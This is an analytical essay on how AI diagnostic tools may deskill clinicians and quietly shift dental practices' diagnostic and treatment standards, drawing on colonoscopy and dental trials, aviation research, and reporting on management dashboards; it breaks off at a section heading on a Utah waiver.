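Checking a tool's work is sometimes easier than doing the work. A dentist who has become slow at finding decay may still see at a glance that the software has marked a filling as decay. But catching a lesion that the software missed means searching the whole image, which is the task the practice bought the software to help with. In *AI and the double competence gap in dental education*, Krumsvik, Klock and Bratteberg (2026) make the same point to dental schools, arguing that responsible use of AI requires enough knowledge to recognise when its output is incomplete, inaccurate or clinically inappropriate.

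Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguish deskilling from "upskilling inhibition", in which trainees never get the practice they need to build a skill. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, notes that other writers call upskilling inhibition "never-skilling". He also describes accounts in which working with AI distorts a clinician's judgement rather than weakening it. For example, a student who learns to read X-rays alongside a tool that rarely marks faint decay might pick up the tool's errors along with the skill, and come to see faint shadows as normal.

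Learning the tool's errors may be the worst of these for oversight, because a second reader is useful only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a tool misses 40 of 100 lesions and a dentist reading alone misses 30. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss about 12. If the dentist has learned from the tool and misses only lesions that it also misses, together they miss 30. The dentist would score 70% on a test of unaided reading in both cases, so the test would reveal the problem only if someone also compared the dentist's misses with the tool's.

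Until recently, most writing about deskilling did not measure it. The 22 articles in Natali and colleagues' systematic review were interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. It is a useful measure of skill because it predicts patients' risk of cancer. Each extra percentage point is associated with a roughly 3% lower risk of cancer appearing between examinations, according to Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*.

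*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021, as part of a trial, to mark suspected growths on the live picture. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, using only days when it was off. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

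The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

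On AI-on days, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients. This was about 3 points higher than on AI-off days, but no higher than before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of these tools, because doctors in the unaided arm often used AI at other times and may have become worse at working without it.

Detection of the most dangerous findings did not fall. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. If they were missing more growths, these were probably mostly small.

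### Other explanations for the fall

Patients in the later period were slightly younger than those in the earlier one, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The researchers were less able to account for why patients were examined, because the reason was unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones.

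Workload is harder to rule out as an explanation. On 1 January 2022, partway through the later period, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, and their colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three. These patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers couldn't check for hurrying because they had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out.

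The two periods also fell in different seasons, and the study had no comparison centre without AI over the same winter. Budzyń and colleagues reply that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a change in patients or pace. If the doctors' skills are that stable, it is also harder to believe that three months of using AI on some days erased skills built over decades.

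Other details make the average harder to interpret. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, which could easily be chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. No account of deskilling predicts such a difference between women and men, so a few individuals or one centre may explain much of the result. Detection also fell most at the centres where it started highest, which the researchers say could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That might explain why detection fell more at some centres than others, but less easily why it fell at all four.

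In patients with at least one detected adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.91 before and 1.92 after. If the doctors had become less observant, they should also have missed some second and third adenomas, lowering this average. The figures therefore fit slightly better with fewer patients having adenomas than with a loss of skill. But the evidence is weak because the confidence interval for the change is wide.

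Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have changed their behaviour without losing skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who use AI regularly become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. In a letter to the journal, two gastroenterologists, Levartovsky and Kopylov, described an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the picture when AI was on. They inferred that doctors were waiting for the software's cues instead of searching systematically. Doctors with that habit might keep waiting for cues even when the AI is off.

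A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the doctor has fallen into a habit of paying less attention or has lost the skill to see it. The difference matters for control because an inattentive doctor can look again and find the growth, while one who has lost the skill can look again and still miss it. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

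### Attempts to repeat the result

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reported a larger test from Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more.

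| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After losing it, neither group performed significantly differently from before they first used it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ran from a 24% fall in the odds of detection to a 12% rise. This excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31%, but a smaller fall remains possible.

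The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. The studies also used different measures. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny adenomas, a count of polyps of at least 5 mm would not show that. The experienced Norwegians did no better with the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the third phase, which could have hidden some deskilling. Three of them also did no more than 25 colonoscopies in that phase.

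A Japanese study resembles the Polish one more closely, because its doctors kept working both with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years after it put detection software in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the other doctors' rates held steady. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and this could have hidden some loss of skill.

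Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers among the 2,356 patients examined without AI and only 16 among the same number examined with it. They suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for the software to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. Such differences seem the likelier explanation, but they also weaken the study's reassuring result, which depends on the same data.

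Sánchez classes the Polish result as a "signal", the review's label for findings that rest on a single study or on a design open to confounding. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that researchers still need to confirm the phenomenon, but that people who use AI tools should know they risk losing some skills. Present evidence makes it plausible that doctors who regularly use a detection tool search less well on days without it, but nobody has shown a lasting loss of skill in experienced doctors.

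### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with heavy automation for much longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and handle the controls, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

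In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers cite a different aviation study as evidence that too much automation has also diminished pilots' manual skills.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has responded with safety alerts and advisory circulars, which are guidance rather than binding rules. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, summarise the advice: pilots should maintain their manual flying skills, stay mentally "in the loop" and keep checking that the automation's outputs are reasonable. The advice therefore includes paying attention while the autopilot is on as well as practising flying by hand.

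The finding about thinking probably carries over to clinics. Dentists are unlikely to forget what decay looks like, but they may more easily lose the skill of keeping their own picture of a case. That means knowing, before they look at the software's marks, which of the patient's teeth are at risk and what has changed since the last X-ray. Without that picture, they have nothing to compare the software's output with, much like a pilot who has lost track of the aircraft's position.

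The comparison between pilots and dentists is weaker in other respects. An autopilot flies the aircraft, whereas an imaging tool only marks an image that the dentist still sees, so dentists who want to keep up their skills can practice at every appointment. But pilots find out quickly when they have flown badly, and examiners regularly test them in simulators. A dentist who overlooks early decay may not find out for years, if ever, and most dentists have no equivalent of a co-pilot.

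### Trainees and new dentists

Experienced clinicians can at least fall back on skills they learned before using AI. The physician Rachael Bedard writes in *AI made me a better doctor*, a 2026 article in The Straits Times, that she uses AI all the time in her practice but worries about its effect on her students and residents. Vaishya and Vaish give the example of a trainee surgeon facing a complex fracture, who would traditionally read the images, propose a plan and defend it to a senior colleague. If software supplies the classification and the plan at once, the trainee may become good at verifying answers without learning to produce them.

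An experiment outside medicine supports this worry. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task and let half use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest*. The AI users did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would most need to supervise an assistant.

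Colonoscopy training provides evidence in the other direction. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six Polish doctors, three of whom had trained with detection software and three without. The researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor then did alone, without the software. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook, in 12.5% of patients, against 7.1%.

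This result is less certain than it looks from the 6,000 patients, because the comparison of training methods involved only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned. One or two naturally careful doctors in the AI group could account for the gap. Still, the researchers plausibly suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught the doctors in that group to inspect the bowel in detail. They spent a median of 9 minutes withdrawing the camera, compared with 8 for the others, although this figure was missing for 38% of examinations.

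Altal and colleagues pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that adenoma detection by trainees and less experienced doctors was about 7 percentage points higher while they used AI. They caution that this doesn't show that AI makes doctors more competent when they work without it. The inexperienced Norwegians illustrate the difference, since they clearly improved with the software but kept no significant gain without it.

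Feedback may explain why the Polish trainees seemed to learn from AI but the engineers did not. The colonoscopy trainees still had to steer the camera and look for themselves. When the software marked something they had overlooked, they could see their mistake at once, and a pathologist later identified the tissue. The coding assistant, by contrast, could do much of the engineers' work for them. A dental imaging tool falls in between. It can show a student a shadow they missed, but usually no one finds out whether the shadow was decay unless a dentist opens the tooth. A student who assumes every mark is correct will also learn the tool's errors.

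For dental students the evidence is mostly indirect. The Amsterdam students' detection hardly changed with the software, but we can't tell from this what months of training with it would do. Krumsvik and colleagues propose assessing students on the same case twice. A student would first diagnose a dental injury and plan its treatment alone, then examine an AI recommendation and justify accepting, changing or rejecting it. Teachers would grade both stages against clinical guidelines rather than on agreement with the software. Without the unaided stage, a school could not tell whether a student was competent or was relying on the software. Krumsvik and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal still needs testing.

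### Skills that deserve to be lost

Medicine has dropped many skills without harm, and continuing to teach all of them would waste training time. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because better technology lets them handle many of those complications without open surgery.

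van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the Polish study, make a similar argument about colonoscopy. If software reliably watches for growths, doctors can give more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

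That condition is stricter than it sounds. Open surgery was a fallback for when keyhole surgery failed, and a better fallback could replace it. Reading an X-ray unaided is both a fallback and the way a dentist discovers that the software has failed. A practice that loses this skill loses its means of noticing the failure as well as its means of working without the software. Chehade's account also leaves out what happened to patients with complications in the years before the technology caught up.

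A practice can therefore let its staff lose a skill if they would still notice the tool's errors some other way and could do the task without the tool. Charting existing crowns and fillings by hand is probably one such skill, since anyone who looks in the mouth can see a mistake. Some loss of speed may also be acceptable, since a dentist who now takes five minutes to read an X-ray instead of one can still check a sample of the software's work.

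To oversee an AI tool, dentists still need to be able to search an unmarked image and find most of what it is likely to miss. They also need to be able to examine the patient, which supplies evidence that the software did not produce. They need to stay practiced at deciding whether a lesion needs treatment, since a correctly marked lesion may still be better left alone. Finally, they need to know where a particular product tends to fail, a skill their teachers never had to learn.

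Preserving old skills may not be enough if the software starts reporting things those skills were never meant to judge. Germenis argues that precision medicine is regrouping patients by molecular features and predicted risk, so doctors may keep all their traditional diagnostic skills and find that those skills no longer fit the categories in use. Similarly, a dental program might stop marking visible decay and instead score each tooth's chance of decaying within five years. A dentist who reads X-rays well could not tell from the image alone whether the score was right.

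## How can a dental practice hand over decisions without deciding to?

A dentist can read X-rays well and still have little say over which teeth the practice fills. Other people choose the software, its settings, what the patient sees on the screen and what the managers count. Each choice may be small and sensible, but together they can let the software set the practice's standard for treating decay without anyone deciding that it should.

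In a hypothetical practice with four dentists, the owner buys a program that marks decay on bitewings, hoping it will catch what the dentists miss at the end of a long day. Nobody changes the settings. The marks appear as soon as an X-ray opens, the dentists turn the screen towards the patient, and the marked teeth go into the treatment plan. A year later the owner starts getting a monthly report of marked teeth that no one has treated. Researchers have not followed a real practice through all of these steps, but there is evidence about most of them separately.

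### The settings that come with the purchase

Buying the program is an explicit decision, and the owner can usually reverse it by cancelling the subscription. But the owner decided only to get help reading X-rays. The program also comes with a standard for what counts as decay, which its developers chose without knowing anything about this practice.

*The ADEPT study* (Devlin, Williams and colleagues, 2021), which tested a program called AssistDent, shows how developers arrive at such a standard. Five specialist radiologists and a professor of restorative dentistry marked decay on bitewings from a teaching hospital and several general practices. At least three of them examined each image independently. If even one of them marked a spot as decay confined to the enamel, the researchers counted it as decay. They used these answers both to train the software and to test it.

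The developers could have required two experts to agree on each lesion instead of counting every expert's marks. That would have removed some doubtful lesions and probably produced software that marks fewer teeth. Neither rule is wrong. Counting every mark makes sense for a tool that prompts a second look, but it is riskier if the marks lead straight to treatment. A practice owner won't know which rule the developers used without asking.

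The owner could have asked how often the tool is wrong at its default settings, and tried it on some of the practice's old X-rays before paying. The dentists could have asked for a higher threshold, or for some types of mark to be turned off, if the product allows it. The developers had the most freedom to choose differently, but they couldn't have known whether this practice drills early decay or watches it.

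### How a threshold becomes a diagnostic standard

ADEPT also measured how much the software changed what dentists reported. Twenty-three dentists read 24 bitewings, with 12 dentists randomly assigned to see the software's prompts and 11 to work without them. The images showed 65 enamel lesions and 241 healthy surfaces. The prompts raised sensitivity from 44.3% to 75.8% but lowered specificity from 96.3% to 85.4%, so the share of healthy surfaces wrongly marked as having lesions rose from 3.7% to 14.6%.

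Three of the four authors were directors or staff of the company that makes AssistDent, so an independent repeat of the study would be useful. But random assignment makes the comparison fairly convincing, and the authors openly reported the increase in false alarms.

The study used images with more decay than usual. To see what the same rates would mean in a practice, suppose its dentists examine 1,000 tooth surfaces, 10% of which have enamel decay.

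| Of 1,000 surfaces, 100 decayed | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decayed surfaces found | 44 | 76 |
| Decayed surfaces missed | 56 | 24 |
| Healthy surfaces marked as decayed | 33 | 131 |
| Share of findings that are correct | 57% | 37% |

With AI, the dentists find about 32 more lesions and raise about 98 more false alarms. For any number of surfaces N, of which a share p are decayed, the changes are

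extra lesions found = N × p × (0.758 − 0.443)

extra false alarms = N × (1 − p) × (0.146 − 0.037)

When 10% of surfaces are decayed, the practice gets about three extra false alarms for each extra lesion it finds. At 5%, it gets between six and seven. The extra lesions outnumber the extra false alarms only when more than about a quarter of surfaces are decayed, which might be true of some high-risk patients but not of people with healthy mouths who come for regular check-ups. The same setting can therefore suit one practice but not another, or only some of a practice's patients.

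Before the software arrived, each of the four dentists in the imagined practice judged for themselves how dark a shadow must be to count as decay, and they may never have compared their thresholds. Once the software is on every screen, they start to report what it marks, and the developers' threshold gradually becomes the practice's. New dentists then learn it as the way the practice reads X-rays.

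An audit could make that standard official. Devlin and colleagues suggest that AI-supported detection might serve as a standard for auditing how dentists diagnose decay, and that testing would identify clinicians who vary too much. Such an audit could find dentists who miss a lot of decay. But it could also penalise good judgement, because a dentist who correctly left those 98 extra healthy surfaces alone would appear to have missed 98 lesions. To avoid this, the practice needs a reference that doesn't depend on the tool, such as an expert panel or what dentists find when they open teeth.

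Someone at the practice could explain who bought the software, when, and how to cancel it, but there might be no one who could tell a patient who decided that such a faint shadow counts as decay. The practice can properly decide to buy the software and still passively cede control when its diagnostic standard changes.

### Marks that appear before the dentist looks

The dentists in ADEPT's AI group opened each image with the software's arrows already on it. They could add, move or delete arrows before pressing a button to save. A dentist who pressed it without changing any arrows would have submitted the software's reading as their own. That took one click, whereas disagreeing meant deciding which arrows to change and clicking for each one.

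The screen's layout is a design choice. The program could instead open with a plain image and show its marks on request, or ask the dentist to record a reading first. How a program presents its advice may also matter. *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised study in which students shown marks on the image agreed more with wrong AI advice in certain difficult cases.

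In the imagined practice, the dentists could also hide the marks themselves, but they have to remember to do it for each patient, and a dentist who is running late gains nothing that day by doing so. A manager who wanted independent readings would have to change the default or allow more time. If the manager does neither, the dentists' habits will depend largely on how the vendor set up the screen.

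### What patients see

Vendors and professional bodies recommend showing the marks to patients. The American Dental Association's *The Future of Dental Practice Management* describes a dentist going over new findings during the appointment and switching the annotations on and off. In RDH's *AI in dental hygiene*, hygienist Katie Bale compares patients first seeing colour on their X-rays to the moment *The Wizard of Oz* turns from black and white to colour. She adds that the colour makes it easy to point out what a previous clinician may not have seen.

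Showing patients the software's marks on their X-rays has real benefits. Most people can't read an X-ray, and a patient who can see where the supposed problem is can ask better questions or take the picture to another dentist. But once the patient has seen a coloured box on a tooth, the dentist will find it harder to disagree with the software. A dentist who thinks the box is wrong has to explain why an expensive program found decay where there is none, and if the tooth later goes bad, the patient will remember the box. The dentist can avoid that awkward conversation by treating the tooth, or at least by taking the mark more seriously than it deserves.

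The patient may also take the software's mark as independent support for the dentist's advice. But if the dentist read the image after the software had marked it, the mark may have influenced that advice.

Of everyone involved, the dentist could most easily have chosen differently here. They could edit the marks before turning the screen, so that the patient sees findings a professional has accepted. A practice could make this a rule, though it would take a little longer and the display would lose some of the drama that makes it persuasive.

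### From a mark to a filling

False alarms need not do much harm. When decay has not gone beyond the enamel, dentists can often stop or reverse it with fluoride, advice about diet and cleaning, or a resin that seals the lesion. If an AI tool wrongly marks a healthy tooth as decayed, the patient may get some unnecessary advice and perhaps a coat of fluoride. Drilling does more harm because the lost part of the tooth doesn't grow back. A filled tooth also tends to need larger fillings over time and may eventually have to come out.

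Devlin and colleagues therefore argue that false alarms pose minimal risk, provided dentists follow guidelines and do not fill teeth that have only enamel decay. The benefit of the extra true findings depends on much the same condition. If a dentist drills the 32 extra lesions the software helped find, earlier detection may have led some patients to get fillings they never needed.

A randomised trial led by Sarah Mertens at the Charité hospital in Berlin tested whether dentists would stay conservative in their treatment choices when using AI. According to DrBicuspid's *AI system improves dentists' ability to detect caries* (2021), 22 dentists each read 20 bitewing X-rays, ten with the AI software dentalXrai Pro and ten without. They could switch the software's marks on and off. For each lesion, they chose no treatment, non-invasive treatment such as fluoride varnish, sealing with resin, or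 invasive treatment such as a filling.

Overall sensitivity rose from 0.72 to 0.81 with the software, and specificity did not change significantly. Experienced readers in the Amsterdam study found less decay with the same product, so you can't predict from the product alone which way a practice's standard will move. Invasive treatment also rose, from 17% to 24% of decisions about enamel lesions and from 55% to 66% of decisions about early dentine lesions, those no deeper than the outer third of the dentine. Both increases were statistically significant. Non-invasive treatment of enamel lesions rose less, from 32% to 36%.

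Better detection might explain some of the extra drilling of enamel lesions, which the software did help dentists find. It is a weaker explanation for early dentine lesions, because the trial found no significant improvement in detecting those. The dentists seem to have noticed about as many as before and chosen to drill more of them. Perhaps a mark on the screen made a borderline lesion look more serious or made the dentist surer that it was real.

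Some of those extra fillings would be appropriate, since some early dentine lesions need them. The dentists were also choosing treatment from X-rays, and might have drilled less after looking in the patient's mouth. But it is not reassuring that invasive treatment rose when the software only marked decay and nobody had money at stake.

A rough example combines the trial and the ADEPT figures. Suppose a practice drills one in five of the enamel lesions its dentists report, about midway between the trial's two rates, and drills real lesions and false alarms at the same rate. Of the 130 extra findings in the earlier example, it would drill about 26, and around 20 of those surfaces would be healthy. The actual number of healthy surfaces drilled would probably be lower, because examining the patient should expose some false alarms. A firm rule against drilling enamel lesions would reduce that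 number to zero if everyone followed it and judged the depth correctly.

Estimates of AI's cost-effectiveness also depend on how dentists treat the decay they find. *Cost-effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Proximal Caries Detection* (Schwendicke, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) modelled what would happen to teeth over a lifetime if dentists used AI. According to a review by Sahoo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), *Economic evaluation of AI-based oral disease screening*, teeth in the model lasted an average of 64 years with AI and 62 without, at a cost of €298 rather than €322. This advantage depended on dentists managing early lesions without fillings.

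*Cost-effectiveness of AI for caries detection* (Schwendicke, Mertens and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with the treatment choices dentists had made in the trial, and the advantage disappeared. Teeth lasted 49 years and cost €330 with or without AI. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this to the more invasive treatment, which offset the benefit of finding more decay. Each model allows a comparison of AI with no AI, but the 49 and 64 years can't be compared with each other because they come from different models. The software improved detection in both models, but patients benefited only in the one that assumed conservative treatment.

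Treatment plans can move the decision further from the dentist. The American Dental Association describes software that labels decay and other problems with treatment options and identifies teeth whose bone loss exceeds the criteria for gum treatment. If these options are added to a draft plan automatically, the dentist has to remove the treatments they don't want, and anything they overlook stays in. Fewer than 5% of dentists in the ADA's survey use AI for treatment recommendations, but a practice that copies every tooth the software marks into the plan by hand gets much the same result.

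As a remedy, the Mertens trial's researchers suggest that companies add evidence-based treatment recommendations to the software for lesions of each depth. Greater sensitivity would then lead to "better, not necessarily more invasive care", as Dental Tribune's *Study highlights how artificial intelligence can be used for detection of caries* (2021) quotes them. This could work, because a hurried dentist who accepts a default of "monitor" for an enamel lesion does no drilling. But the practice would then depend on the software for its treatment standard as well as its diagnostic one, and a later update or a new owner could change the default. The dentists could avoid that by writing down their own treatment rule for each depth of decay before the software arrives, and checking the defaults against it.

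There is still little evidence about this step. *Artificial Intelligence Integrated with Intraoral Digital Imaging in Dental Caries Detection* notes that research has focused on how much more decay dentists find with AI, with little attention to whether unnecessary treatment follows. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence During Caries Detection*, a trial protocol from April 2025, proposes comparing invasive and non-invasive treatment decisions with and without AI.

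### When managers can see the findings

Until recently, the manager of a practice could see what a dentist billed for but not what the dentist had decided not to treat, such as a small shadow the dentist chose to watch. Imaging software can now give the manager a list of such shadows, though the list may be wrong. This changes their relationship, since the dentist's "real authority", in Aghion and Tirole's terms, came partly from the manager's lack of information.

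Vendors and consultants present this as a selling point. On The Jameson Files, a podcast from a dental consultancy, a speaker describes Pearl, a widely used imaging program, as the first to give a practice a full report of its "undiagnosed treatment", as distinct from treatment that patients have turned down. The phrase implies that someone should have offered treatment for every finding, when the dentist may have judged the spot healthy, or found early decay and decided to monitor it.

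In the example of 1,000 surfaces, the dentists using AI reported 207 enamel findings, of which 76 were real. A dentist who followed the guidelines would drill none of them. If a manager's report counted only fillings as treatment, it would show 207 untreated findings for this dentist and none for a dentist who drilled them all.

Such reports matter most in the large groups run by dental service organisations (DSOs), where dentists formally remain in charge of care. Smile Brands, for example, handles administration, marketing and finance for 600 locations under more than 80 brand names, through exclusive long-term agreements with dental groups, according to a June announcement by Pearl (2026). Private equity firms, which buy companies to improve their returns and usually resell them, are also active in dentistry. Jacobin's *Private Equity Is Coming for Your Teeth* cites a watchdog's count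 of 161 private equity deals in dentistry in 2024, more than in any other part of health care. That count is more reliable than the article's claims about the harms that followed, because Jacobin is a socialist magazine critical of private equity, and the hygienist it quotes on the harms works in private practices and has heard about them from others.

Pearl announced that Smile Brands is putting Pearl's software into offices across the group after a successful pilot. The companies say the pilot improved how clinicians presented diagnoses, and that more patients accepted treatment the same day. They also promise "system-level visibility", help spotting trends in treatment planning, and less variation between dentists, while preserving clinicians' autonomy.

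The announcement is marketing. It is evidence of what the companies consider a success, but it doesn't establish what happens in those offices. It gives no figures for the pilot and doesn't report whether the treatment that patients accepted was necessary. Same-day acceptance is an odd measure of good diagnosis, because it would rise whether patients understood their disease better or had less time to think. Accepting treatment the same day also leaves no time for a second opinion.

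The best-known account of AI and overtreatment in dentistry comes from former *Wall Street Journal* columnist Joanna Stern, in her 2026 book *I Am Not a Robot* and interviews about it. According to Landymore's retelling in *Dentists Are Using AI to Scare Patients Into Unnecessary Dental Work*, a dentist using Pearl told Stern that she had a lot of plaque and needed gum treatment over four sessions, costing thousands of dollars. Several other dentists looked and thought the problem wasn't that bad. They recommended better cleaning at home, and she never had the treatment.

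People who work in dental offices told Stern that their bosses were pushing the software because the bosses could now see its readings and question staff about findings that had not led to treatment, with questions such as "Why didn't you drill it?" If this is accurate, the dentist in such an office still signs the chart but has to justify each disagreement with the software to a boss who profits when the dentist agrees with it.

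The testimony has serious limits. Landymore doesn't name the staff, give the number of people or offices, or include a reply from the bosses. Stern was also looking for such stories. In the transcript in StationLM's *Joanna Stern* (2026), she told the physician Eric Topol that she became obsessed with the subject and asked everyone she knew whether they knew any dentists. Topol told his own story about an expensive and pointless deep cleaning, but did not say that AI was involved. People with a grievance are also more likely to come forward than people whose managers leave them alone. The accounts make it credible that some managers use the software this way, particularly as consultants advertise reports suited to the purpose, but the accounts can't show how common this is.

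Pearl's chief executive, Ophir Tanz, replied on the company's website in May 2026 with *AI in Dentistry* (Tanz, 2026), arguing that the case reflects an old problem: dentists often disagree. He writes that when Pearl asked 136 dentists to review 11 X-rays, they were never unanimous and agreed on any given problem less than half the time. He adds that the dentists Stern consulted accepted that there was plaque and disagreed only about treatment. He stresses that the software flags areas for review and does not diagnose.

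Tanz's point about Stern's own case is fair. By her account, the other dentists saw what the AI had marked and judged it mild, so the original dentist's recommendation was at least as much to blame as the software. But Tanz also writes that Pearl's coloured marks make it clearer to patients "when and where treatment is needed", which is hard to reconcile with a tool that only flags areas for a dentist to check. He also doesn't address the more serious allegation, from staff who said their managers had questioned them.

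Schuhmacher (2026), a colleague and Pearl's director of clinical AI, came closer two months later in *Dentistry's Trust Problem*. She writes that the concern about upselling "may sometimes be true" and that good practice is the dentist's responsibility. She gives a sensible example of a small area of decay that she might monitor in a patient who comes every six months, while another dentist might reasonably treat it. A manager with a list of untreated findings could easily count her patient as a missed sale.

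Whether this is passive ceding depends on who decided what. If executives set a target for treating marked teeth, that explicit decision removes some of the dentist's control, but the dentist can at least identify it and object. Control may also shift more gradually. Executives might buy the software for consistency and get the dashboard with it. A regional manager then starts asking about the largest gaps between findings and treatment. Nobody orders the dentists to drill, but those who treat more of the marked teeth face fewer questions, and after some months they stop thinking of borderline cases as uncertain.

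The executives could have kept individual findings out of performance reviews and pay. The vendor could have designed the report to record a dentist's reason for rejecting a mark, so that "healthy" and "monitoring" would not look like neglect. An employed dentist has fewer options, mainly documenting those reasons, complaining, or leaving.

### Dentistry before the software

Dentists' judgment was fallible and open to outside pressure before AI, and a fair comparison should account for that. In *I, Dentist*, an MIT thesis, Davis describes a field with a reputation for misdiagnosis and overtreatment, and attributes it partly to economic pressure and partly to ambiguous cases. Managers could press dentists to sell more crowns even without software to justify the treatment.

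Dentists in ADEPT who worked without AI missed more than half of the enamel lesions. In a 1985 study that Devlin and colleagues cite, researchers examined teeth that orthodontic patients were about to have removed and found only 36.7% of the enamel decay. Devlin and colleagues add that British patients get preventive care less often than they should. A practice that drifts into following a sensitive tool could be an improvement for patients whose early decay would otherwise go unnoticed until it needed a filling, even if nobody chose the standard and the dentists have less control than before.

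There is less evidence that a shared tool also makes dentists more consistent with one another. In ADEPT, sensitivity varied about as much among dentists using AI as among those without it (standard deviations of 9.9 and 10.1 percentage points). Specificity varied roughly twice as much with AI (5.7 points against 2.9), evidently because some dentists accepted far more false marks than others. The Amsterdam general dentists did become more alike, so the effect may depend on the product and how people use it.

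A stronger argument for the software is that it could expose bad practice. In The New Republic's *More Reasons to Hate the Dentist*, journalist Ferris Jabr describes John Lund, a Californian dentist who performed 18 root canals on one patient within five years. Brendon Zeidler, who took over the practice, noticed that he was earning much less than Lund had reported, then went through decades of patient files to show that Lund's rate of procedures was abnormally high. Jabr doubts that anyone would otherwise have discovered what Lund had done. Software that compared old X-rays with the treatment Lund billed might have taken only days to flag teeth with no visible disease.

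But Lund owned the practice, so a management dashboard would have reported to him. The errors a dashboard helps catch depend on who reads it and which mismatches they look for. An owner has a financial reason to investigate only the teeth that the software marked and nobody filled, because filling them would bring in new income, whereas the practice already has the income from fillings on unmarked teeth. To find both kinds of error, a practice would have to review a sample of each and ask someone whose pay doesn't depend on the answer to judge them. An insurer pays for the treatment, so it has the opposite incentive, to question fillings on unmarked teeth.

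## Can insurers, companies or governments take decisions away from a profession?

An insurer can take a decision away from a dentist who has read an X-ray correctly by refusing to pay for the filling. The dentists in the imagined practice could regain some control by hiding the software's marks until they had looked at the X-ray themselves, but such habits wouldn't change a decision made outside the practice. Clinicians can at least object to such a decision, as doctors in Utah did in 2026 after the state let software renew prescriptions.

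### The waiver in Utah

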